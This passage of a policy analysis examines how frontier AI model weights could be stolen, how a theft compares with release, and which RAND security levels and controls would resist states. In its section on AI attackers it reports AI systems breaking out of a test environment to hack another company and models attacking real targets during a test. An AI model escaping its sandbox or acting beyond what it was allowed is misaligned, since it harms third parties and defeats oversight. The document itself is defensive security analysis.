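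Relying on expert ratings was reasonable because there were no thefts to study. Some of the experts had worked in government and may have known of operations they couldn't describe. But people who defend networks for a living may overrate attackers. The ratings also date from 2024, before AI systems became good at finding software flaws.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't give the chance of a theft, because they cover what an attacker could do, not how often anyone tries. They also can't simply be added up, because the routes may share weaknesses. If each of 38 routes independently had a 5% chance of working, an attacker who tried all of them would have an 86% chance of success. If all the routes depended on the same weakness, such as careless control over who can reach the weights, the chance could be as low as 5%. Real attacks are somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. A long list of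 routes doesn't by itself show that theft is likely, but it does mean that closing one or two of them won't achieve much.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two unnamed people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters couldn't verify the report.

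Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This statement is also the best indication that RAND was the assessor. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) says that RAND wrote the standards, but not that it applied them.

The objection matters for the exact rating. An outsider can't check whether a company enforces its rule that two people must approve access to the weights, or whether anybody reads the alerts overnight. An outside review could miss holes as easily as good protections, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is hard to interpret.

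The objection matters much less for the claim about states, because Anthropic had already conceded most of that claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses weight security. In ai.rud.is' summary, the company's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Faisal quotes the report as putting two groups "out of scope": sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who string together zero-days (software flaws that nobody else knows about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop these groups at present, though it was investing heavily in becoming able to.

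Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which defined the standard, put only some state attackers out of scope. It covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques but excluded those that target Anthropic in particular. Its stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what such groups could already do. That's plausible for a model whose main danger is helping an amateur make a known weapon, since a state with a weapons programme doesn't need the help. It is much less plausible for a model that speeds up AI research, because that could help a state a great deal.

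Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word that its protection against the thieves who are in scope is adequate. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls and attaches caveats to six of them, but the public version blacks out the caveats and doesn't identify the six. There are good reasons not to publish a list of weak points, though.

There is less evidence on OpenAI, and most of it comes from the Financial Times' sources. But those sources rate the two companies alike, and Anthropic says the whole industry's security falls short against state attackers, so OpenAI is probably not much better protected.

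### Criminals, insiders and states

These companies are better prepared for criminal gangs than for any other thieves. Gangs also have trouble making money from a stolen model. Banerjee doubted that even a state could profit by selling access to one, and a gang has fewer chips than a state. A gang could instead demand a ransom by threatening to publish the files, and a developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model might well pay.

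Criminals have probably had little success stealing weights so far. If gangs were regularly stealing them for ransom, somebody would probably have talked by now, or a victim would have refused to pay and the weights would have leaked. This could change as models become more valuable, and companies with security at or just below SL3 have no safety margin against the more capable gangs. A gang might also find a government willing to buy the weights.

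#### People with access

An insider already has some of the access that a hacker has to gain. Ding needed no special skill to take Google's files, and nobody stopped him for a year. If a second person has to approve access, weights should be harder to copy than documents, and an ordinary employee acting alone on impulse would probably fail.

The worry is an insider who knows how the controls work, perhaps because they helped build them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who have few resources but real access. If this group overlaps with the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic excludes, that would explain how a company could meet most of SL3 and still fall slightly short.

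People other than employees can be insiders too. The people who got into Mythos Preview worked for vendors, and data-centre staff and cloud providers may also have physical or technical access to the machines. A government can recruit any of these people or threaten their families. A theft by an employee working with a foreign intelligence service would combine inside access with a state's resources, and would involve both groups that Anthropic leaves out of scope.

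#### Governments

States have the means to steal weights. Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft in late 2023, read senior executives' emails and later reached some of the company's source code. Google said in 2010 that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Both are large companies with far more security experience than most AI developers. Neither case involved weights, but intelligence services that can do this could probably also reach a newer company's model.

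There is good evidence of demand as well. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to American agencies, six China-based firms ran large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through their answers. The campaigns show how much these firms want the models, but also that they could get some of the abilities more easily than by stealing the weights. According to ai.rud.is' paraphrase of its August report, Anthropic expects weight theft to become comparatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make their models' answers less useful for training.

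AI discoveries give intelligence services another motive to steal weights. Faisal reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency called recent unpublished discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A rival intelligence service would presumably want those discoveries or, failing that, the models that made them.

However, a state may find a developer's training methods more useful than any one model. It would also need enough chips to run a stolen model on a useful scale, and it might fear retaliation if someone traced the theft. A government might therefore not make a particular model a top priority, but these obstacles don't help much if it does. Since Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop a determined state, the chance of such a theft depends mostly on whether one tries.

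### AI on both sides

RAND defined its attackers by people, time and money. AI makes those definitions less stable because it changes how much a given number of people can do. If ten hackers with good AI tools can do what 100 specialists could do in 2024, a company whose security was designed to stop a criminal gang will face gangs whose capabilities are closer to a state's, on the same budget. Its security can become inadequate even if none of its controls get worse.

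There were signs of this in 2026. In a September report on misuse of its models, which covered cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and "with fewer resources". It considered this a bigger danger than the AI-generated exploits that get most of the attention.

Finding new software flaws is getting easier too. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that, in testing, Mythos Preview identified thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The out-of-scope state attackers use such flaws, and their scarcity used to help protect everyone. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now'* that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised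 for cyberattacks were only months away.

AI systems have also attacked real targets on their own. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported that in July OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and giving them internet access. According to ai.rud.is, a model took action against real targets in ten of the runs (8%), and one tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. That rate is low for an attacker who needs one particular attempt to succeed, but software can easily try again.

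Defenders can use the same abilities. According to Digital Watch, the improvements that make Mythos Preview better at exploiting flaws also make it better at patching them. A developer can use its new model before anyone else and have it search the company's own systems for flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic also gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos Preview to help secure important software, which should benefit AI companies that run the same software.

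The size of the defender's advantage from this is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper and openly available models could already do much of what Mythos could. If they're right, withholding the best model keeps less capability from attackers than it seems to, and gives the defender a smaller head start.

A head start also helps a developer only if it fixes flaws before attackers exploit them. A developer can find a flaw in an afternoon but need weeks to fix it on every machine without disrupting a training run, and an attacker needs only one unfixed machine. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in its August report that it expected models' abilities to improve faster than defences mature. For now, attackers have probably gained more than defenders, at least against companies that are adding new data centres and suppliers every few months.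 A developer that slowed down and used its best models to secure its own systems might reverse that.

### How long the weights are exposed

A small risk of theft adds up over time. If a model has a 5% chance of being stolen in any given year, the chance is about 0.4% over one month, 2.5% over six months, and 14% over three years. In practice, the risk isn't constant. An intruder who is already inside the network when training finishes may take the model in the first week, and a new model is worth more to a thief than a two-year-old one.

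Trained weights remain exposed to theft whether or not the developer releases the model. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates internally without intending to release, so the company probably has other sets of unreleased weights.

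Axios doesn't say when staff began using Model 2, but Mowshowitz notes that the report covered events up to 15 July, so the model presumably existed by then. If Anthropic has kept the model and stuck to its plan, the weights had been exposed to theft for nearly five months by early December, with no release to trigger a check.

Anthropic reviewed the risks before staff began using Model 2, and started with a limited deployment in places with better controls. Mowshowitz welcomed this but noted that the review was much shorter than a full assessment and relied mostly on evidence from older checkpoints. He also thought it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, and complained on thezvi that the company was still protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 standard.

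Serving customers also increases the exposure by adding copies. Each running copy of a large model is spread over a group of chips. If each group has 16 chips, a company that uses 800 chips for internal work runs 50 copies, while one that serves the public with 80,000 chips runs 5,000. That doesn't make theft a hundred times as likely, because copies in the same building share the same guards and software. The number of separate sites, cloud companies and people involved matters more. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's report gives this as one reason the problem is getting harder, since new computing power keeps coming online at providers whose security is uneven.

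Restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily keep its weights in fewer places. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and Fable 5, which has stronger filters, to the public. The site ai.rud.is reports that the two have identical weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5 from a server for ordinary customers would also have Mythos 5, without the filters.

The length of exposure also limits what a precaution at the end of training can achieve. Suppose the chance of theft is again 5% a year, and a developer releases a model through a service two months after training and retires it 18 months later. The chance of theft is about 0.9% before release and over 7% afterwards, even if the extra copies made for the service don't add to the yearly risk. Locking the files away for those first two months would therefore remove only a small part of the risk, unless the thief's advantage depends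 on getting the model before anyone else can use it. A model like Model 2 is exposed without ever being released, so a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to it.

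## How far theft resembles release

People who want precautions to start at the end of training treat a stolen model as effectively proliferated. This is true of any theft in the sense that the developer can no longer control who uses the model. Whether the model is also as widely available as a released one depends on who stole it and on whether "released" means offered as a service or as a download.

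| | Release through a service | Theft of the weights | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the model? | The developer and the companies that host it | The same, plus the thief and anyone the thief gives it to | Anyone who downloads it |
| Which safeguards remain? | All of them | Only those in the weights, and a thief can remove some of these | The same, but the developer may have prepared the weights for publication |
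| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes, within hours | No, unless someone finds and seizes every copy | No |
| Do defenders know? | Yes, and the developer can see some of the misuse | Perhaps not | Yes, but nobody can see most of the misuse |
| Who supplies the computing power? | The developer | The thief | The user, or a company that hosts the model |

Theft is much like publication in that outsiders can remove the model's safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. But a thief may be the only outsider with the model, and defenders may not know it was stolen.

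### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A stolen copy keeps its refusal training until the thief removes it, and it still lacks any knowledge the developer filtered out of the training data. The safeguards that stay with the developer include classifiers (AI systems that check requests and answers), identity checks, records of what customers ask, and staff who look for misuse.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show how much can depend on safeguards that stay behind when weights are stolen. The two models have "the same underlying model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026). Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation, and work on building frontier AI. When a classifier is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app notifies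 the user. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default. Anthropic lifts the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, the invitation-only version.

The classifiers make a large difference in tests. On hacking tasks, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 does the work. Mythos 5, which is in effect what a thief would have, scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

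Anthropic built the next version the same way. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes them as sharing "identical model weights". It also mentions a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic needs this version for testing, but has to protect its files at least as well as the finished ones, because a thief who stole it wouldn't need to remove the refusal training.

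One of the June tests gives some idea of what an unfiltered model can do. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists had specialist knowledge of plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to establish much, and the task was defensive, but Anthropic considered this the strongest sign in any single test that the model might replace rare expertise. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons.

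When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it thought that a sophisticated and well-resourced state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting at the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were prioritising this, or that they were more likely to get unguarded access to Mythos 5 than to other models on the market. The comparison with other models isn't very reassuring, because stealing Mythos 5 would be worse than stealing a weaker model even if both were equally easy to steal.

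The safeguards on a service can fail too. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological requests were off for all the contractors who rate its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. But Anthropic still had transcripts, and when it searched them it found no evidence of worrying misuse. A developer whose model is stolen can't do this, because it has no transcripts of how the stolen model is used.

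A theft can also make the service easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A thief with Fable 5's weights could practise attacks on the same model that Anthropic sells, as often as they liked and without anyone noticing. They would still have to get past the service's classifiers, which they wouldn't have unless they had stolen those too.

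In one respect, stolen weights can be more dangerous than published ones. A developer that intends to publish can prepare for the fact that only the safeguards in the weights will remain. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. OpenAI used some protections of this general kind in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reported that even versions retrained to be harmful did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer that intends to sell a service has less reason to build safeguards into the weights. It can leave the knowledge in for the biologists and security teams who need it, and rely on filters to keep it from everyone else. Anyone who steals that model gets the knowledge without the filters.

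### Whether anyone can take the model back

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the evidence was far too weak to justify recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

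Whether or not the order was justified, it shows how quickly a government and a developer can withdraw a service. The order would not have affected a stolen copy. The police could seize a thief's computers if they knew where they were, but they would have to find every copy, and they couldn't do this if the thief worked for a foreign government.

Published weights are nearly impossible to withdraw. Websites that host models can remove the files, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find a saved copy. The same is true when a thief posts a model online, except that the hosting sites have a stronger legal reason to remove it.

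A service also lets the developer see some of the misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic detected and shut down cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns and attempts at biological research on its service. Nobody knows how much it missed. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the US Senate that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success", and that they have to balance preventing misuse against easy access (Toner, 2026). Still, a developer that catches one group can block it and warn the victims.

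When someone publishes weights, defenders can no longer see how the model is misused, but they know that it exists and can download it themselves. A security team can use it to test its own network and see what an attacker would find. A secret theft gives defenders neither the warning nor the model, so it can be worse for them than publication.

### Computing power

A thief needs machines that can hold the model, unlike a customer of a service, who needs only an internet connection. The sizes of Anthropic's models aren't public, but large open-weight models give a rough idea. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. With 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, a thief would need 35 chips just to hold one copy, plus some more for working memory. Compressing the weights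 to half a byte each would cut the 35 chips to 18 but make the model somewhat worse.

If the chips rent for $3 an hour each, 35 of them cost about $105 an hour, which a company or a well-funded gang could afford. An amateur would find it harder, and any thief would struggle to run thousands of copies at once. Someone who can fool a service's safeguards doesn't need to obtain chips, because the developer supplies them.

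Computing power limits a thief working in secret more than it limits the users of a published model. Once a model is public, cloud companies run it for people who can't run it themselves and charge a small amount per request. No reputable company would knowingly do this with a stolen model. A thief can rent machines and load the files without telling anyone what they are, but then has to keep the operation quiet.

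### What different thieves would do

The number of people who get a stolen model depends mostly on the thief. Suppose 1,000 amateurs want a model's help to make a weapon, and a service's filters stop 95% of them. The service helps 50, while published weights could help all 1,000 if they can run the model. A government that steals the model and keeps it secret helps none of them, but it may use the model in its own weapons programme. That programme has trained staff and proper laboratories, and its use of the model could be more dangerous than all 1,000 amateurs.

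#### A state that keeps the model secret

A state could use a stolen model for AI research, espionage, cyberattacks or weapons. The model might be especially useful to a weapons programme because it would answer questions that a hosted service blocks. In a post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic cited American intelligence agencies' view that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic thought access to the raw abilities of frontier models could speed up these programmes.

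Secrecy limits the harm, because a state that wants to hide the theft can't sell the model or give it to many allies, and may avoid attacks that would reveal what it has. Theft is therefore much milder than publication for harms that need many users, such as fraud or amateur attempts at weapons. But secrecy does little to limit harms that need only one capable user. A government with a large supply of chips and a model that automates AI research could gain nearly everything it wanted without anyone else seeing the files.

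The stolen copy may also not stay secret. It has its own guards, staff and suppliers, and another government or a disgruntled official could steal it from the thief. The original developer has no influence over how well the thief protects it.

#### A criminal group that uses or sells it

A gang could use the model to break into companies and run many extortion attempts at once. The gang would have less computing power than a state and probably fewer people who could turn the model's help into a serious weapon. It would also be less patient and more likely to attack hospitals or small companies that wouldn't interest a spy.

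The harm grows if the gang sells the files, because every buyer can resell or publish them. The gang might instead keep the files and sell access to the model, which would amount to a public service without safeguards. The police could shut that service down by seizing the servers, if nobody had made another copy.

For ordinary hacking, a gang may not need to steal a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen Mythos 5 would help a gang mainly with tasks that GLM 5.3 can't do.

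#### A thief who publishes it

A stolen model comes closest to being effectively proliferated when the thief posts the files online, because misusers of every kind can then get a copy. This probably brings fewer benefits than publication by the developer would. Companies and universities have legal reasons to avoid a stolen model, so those best placed to use it for research or defence may hold back while criminals do not. Bengio and colleagues point out that malicious actors with stolen weights wouldn't face the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that encourage leading companies to be careful.

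Once stolen weights leak, the theft is at least no longer secret. Defenders can start preparing for what the model can do, and governments can let them use a copy. In the first days, the developer may be able to help defenders most by sharing its own test results with them.

The case for treating a trained model as if it were released is strongest if a thief is likely to publish or sell it, or if one secret user could do catastrophic harm. The case is weakest if only spies can steal the model and it is dangerous only in the hands of many amateurs. Some models could plausibly fit that second description, because Anthropic's current security aims to stop criminals but not the most capable states.

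### How soon others catch up

Theft adds less to the danger if the thief could soon get a comparable model legally. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, as measured by an index that combines many tests of ability. Its earlier estimate on the same index was three months, while Bengio and colleagues, using data from 2025, put the gap at roughly a year. These figures are averages over different periods, so they don't show a steady trend.

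The gap between closed and open models does seem to have been longer in the early years. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI first offered it to developers. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by that December. The gap could grow again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on feedback from their users.

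The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. Someone planning an attack needs a model that can do unfamiliar work, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap may also differ for a particular dangerous skill, especially if the developers of open models have filtered it out.

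All these estimates start when a closed model is released, but a thief can take it as soon as training ends. If a developer keeps a model to itself for four months and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, a thief who stole the model at the end of training has an eight-month advantage. The comparison also depends on who the thief is. A criminal has to wait for someone to publish an equally good model, while the Chinese government might be able to use a Chinese company's model before its release. Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones is therefore more relevant to that government, though it is only a rough upper limit.

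#### Distillation by six Chinese companies

Some of the catching up comes from distillation. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned of campaigns by six Chinese companies. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms.

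The advisory is good evidence that the American government takes distillation seriously, but it doesn't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. A few billion tokens is very little next to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. The companies must have trained strong base models themselves and used the American models' answers to refine them.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total because of the suspension. If the accusation concerned K3, Moonshot either copied Fable 5 very quickly or had already got most of K3's abilities in other ways.

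Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder by hiding information from customers. According to ai.rud.is, the company shows only summaries of the model's reasoning, and for Fable 5 it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text the model writes between steps. When Anthropic trained base models on the altered transcripts, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

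A thief with the weights can read the model's full reasoning and produce as many transcripts as their chips allow. Theft is therefore better than a customer account even for someone who only wants to distil the model. Theft also works before release. The more distillation shortens the gap after release, the more of a thief's advantage comes from the months before release.

#### Why a few months might matter more

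If the lag is four months, a theft brings most misuse forward by no more than four months. The thief can still do permanent damage in that time, such as by stealing secrets that defenders would have protected once they had a similar model.

The faster progress is, the more each month of the lag matters. METR's calculation from OpenAI's records implies that four months of recent progress have reduced pretraining loss as much as 28 months did between 2022 and 2025. If ability has improved at anything like that rate, a thief with a four-month lead has an advance that used to take more than two years to develop. But loss is a poor measure of ability, and Epoch AI's index shows no such jump. On that index, the earlier three-month gap was about 7 points and the more recent four-month gap about 8, or roughly two points per month in both cases.

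A stronger reason to worry about short lags is that AI increasingly helps to develop AI. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, noted in June that MiniMax says its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If a stolen model helps build a better one, which helps build the next, the thief may keep the advantage after the original model is obsolete. This depends on how much the model speeds up research and how many chips the thief has, because a thief with few chips might be unable to test most ideas, even excellent ones.

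Defenders may not speed up as much as attackers, because installing fixes takes time even when AI finds the flaws quickly. If models improve twice as much in four months as they used to, but a hospital can install only as many updates as before, the same four-month lag leaves the hospital more exposed.

Fast progress also makes stolen models go out of date sooner. A thief who only wants to use the model has to steal a new one every few months to stay ahead, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to catch them. But one theft may be enough if the thief uses the model to speed up their own research.

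## What strong weight security requires and when it could exist

A developer has little influence over what happens to a model once it is stolen, so it has to focus on making theft difficult. RAND's 2024 report proposes measures for each security level. Few of them require new science, but many require special buildings and chips, and the strictest interfere with research and serving customers.

### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

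The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL5 also meets all the requirements of SL3 and SL4. The leading companies are at about SL3 or just below, so the SL4 and SL5 columns mostly list work they have yet to do.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | What it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | At most 100 people can run their own code on the weights, with limited output; at most 20 can copy them | Outside requests pass through simple, special-purpose hardware | Nobody works with the weights alone | Copying by one insider, or by a hacker using an insider's account |
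| Copies | A few central locations | Machines or sites used for nothing else | An isolated network or sealed hardware modules | Theft of a forgotten or poorly guarded copy |
| Networks | Alarms for unusual traffic | A hardware cap on all outgoing data | No outside connections except for essential services | Copying over the internet |
| Chips | No sharing of machines with other organisations | Confidential computing | Tamper-proof modules for models in service | Reading the weights from a hijacked machine |
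| Staff | Background checks, with new screening every six months for people with access | Closer monitoring and some integrity tests | Physical protection for key people | Bribery, blackmail and planted employees |
| Suppliers | Security as good as the developer's own | Audits of hardware and a short list of permitted software | In-house products, or ones that highly reliable experts recommend | Hidden flaws in bought equipment |
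| Sites | Two locked doors or checkpoints | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards and weekly inspections | Break-ins and listening devices |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight | Total failure because of one unknown flaw |

A security layer is independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Defenders need more of these layers to stop states, because states are likely to know about several software flaws that the defenders don't.

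SL3 already changes how researchers work, because even authorised staff can't open the weights as a file. They can use a few approved functions, run their own code on a machine that tightly limits the results it returns, or work freely in a sealed room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND noted that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings don't fit any of these options because they need full access to the weights.

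SL4 assumes that attackers can break software, so hardware has to enforce the most important rules. Changes to the code that handles the weights have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people have time to spot a malicious one. Common machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on many outside components. A company would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own.

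The most important new technology at SL4 is confidential computing. A chip receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them only in a protected area, and runs only code that the developer has approved. Someone who has taken over the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next big step, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use with AI chips.

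The protection that chips give to weights is still incomplete. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips this protection partly depends on the computer's main processor, and that chipmakers don't claim to stop physical attacks. Software companies are building products on such chips, but these are also at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that a public demonstration by OPAQUE used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

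### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 in outline. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a document that attempts to turn that outline into requirements a company could build to. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data-centre firms. The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain. They add to a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST and cover only what a company must start early. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

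The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, smaller isolated areas called "weight enclaves" hold the systems that touch the weights directly. Training, running the model and studying its inner workings all take place in an enclave. Nobody can write code there interactively, and only tested and cryptographically signed programs can run. Any experiments the model designs run in confined machines outside the enclave. An intruder who gets into the research network would still have to break into an enclave to reach the weights.

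Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Two enclaves can't connect directly over a network, so staff must move large amounts of data between them on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding to block electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the machines are processing. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must always be present.

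Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods can't reliably detect any material a sophisticated attacker has planted in outside data to sabotage a model. They also don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series.

### Why preparation takes years

The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to operate at that level all the time, but a company can switch that quickly only if it has already done the slow work.

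Securing a building is slow because shielding has to go into the walls during construction, and a company can't easily add a continuous secure perimeter to a data centre already full of equipment. Chips take even longer to influence. Engineers have to design the security features before the final design goes to manufacturing, so an AI company has to request them while the chip's architecture can still change. If it waits until the chip is on sale, it can only hope for better features in a later generation.

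Staffing is slow as well. The company has to sort every job by how much access it gives, investigate the people in the most sensitive ones, and set up a team to watch for signs that an employee has become disloyal. RAND thought SL4 needed a security team of about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state hackers. Few people have that experience, and every leading AI company would be trying to hire them.

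These dates may be too late for the models that most need the protection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They cite OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei, who said in January 2026 that AI might build its own successor within one or two years. If either forecast is right, such a model could exist before the buildings are ready. Even a fully prepared company would have to protect the finished model at a lower level for up to six months if it waited until training ended to choose SL5.

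SL4 has no comparable public timetable. Parts of it, such as a larger security team and stricter code review, could be in place within a year or so. The hardware would probably take longer, and a company that rents its machines would depend on its cloud provider for it. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4's isolation rules, though a custom arrangement might.

### Limits on outgoing data

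A model's weights are much larger than most of its outputs, so a developer can limit outgoing data enough to make stealing the weights very slow while still letting answers through. The time a theft takes is the size of the weight file divided by the amount of data a thief can take out unnoticed each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file takes 100 days.

| RAND's limit | Data allowed out | Time to move 1 terabyte |
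|---|---|---|
| SL3 example: 400 kilobytes an hour from a research machine | 3.5 gigabytes a year | About 285 years |
| SL4: for example, 5% of the file's size a year | 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 600 gigabytes a year | 20 months |

SL5's limit looks looser than SL4's, but data should rarely leave an SL5 network, and several people have to approve everything that does. Each device that carries data out can also hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

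Attackers can weaken limits like these, so RAND advised developers to set them as if the file were at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, the times in the table fall to about 28 years, two years and two months. Two months is short enough that an SL5 network depends heavily on the people who check what leaves it.

A limit that only slows theft is still worthwhile, because it gives the developer time to notice and may leave the thief with an outdated model. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by about four months, a thief who needs two years to copy a model will end up with one much worse than those anyone can download by then. This helps less if the stolen model has a dangerous ability that open models still lack.

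The method also works only for large models. Thieves could extract a dangerous model of only 30 gigabytes within three weeks at SL5's rate. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a developer would need other controls for such a model. Their draft sets no figure for the limit and leaves each company to calculate one from the size of its model and the thieves it expects.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How disruptive they are may depend on how the model is used. For a 1-terabyte model, SL4's example allows about 137 megabytes a day to leave a protected site. At 3 kilobytes per 500-word answer, that is around 45,000 answers a day, which might be enough for a research team, but a site serving millions of customers would reach the cap almost immediately.

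### Checking a model's answers

A public service therefore needs a way to send out a lot of text without leaking the weights. An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model generated the outgoing answers.

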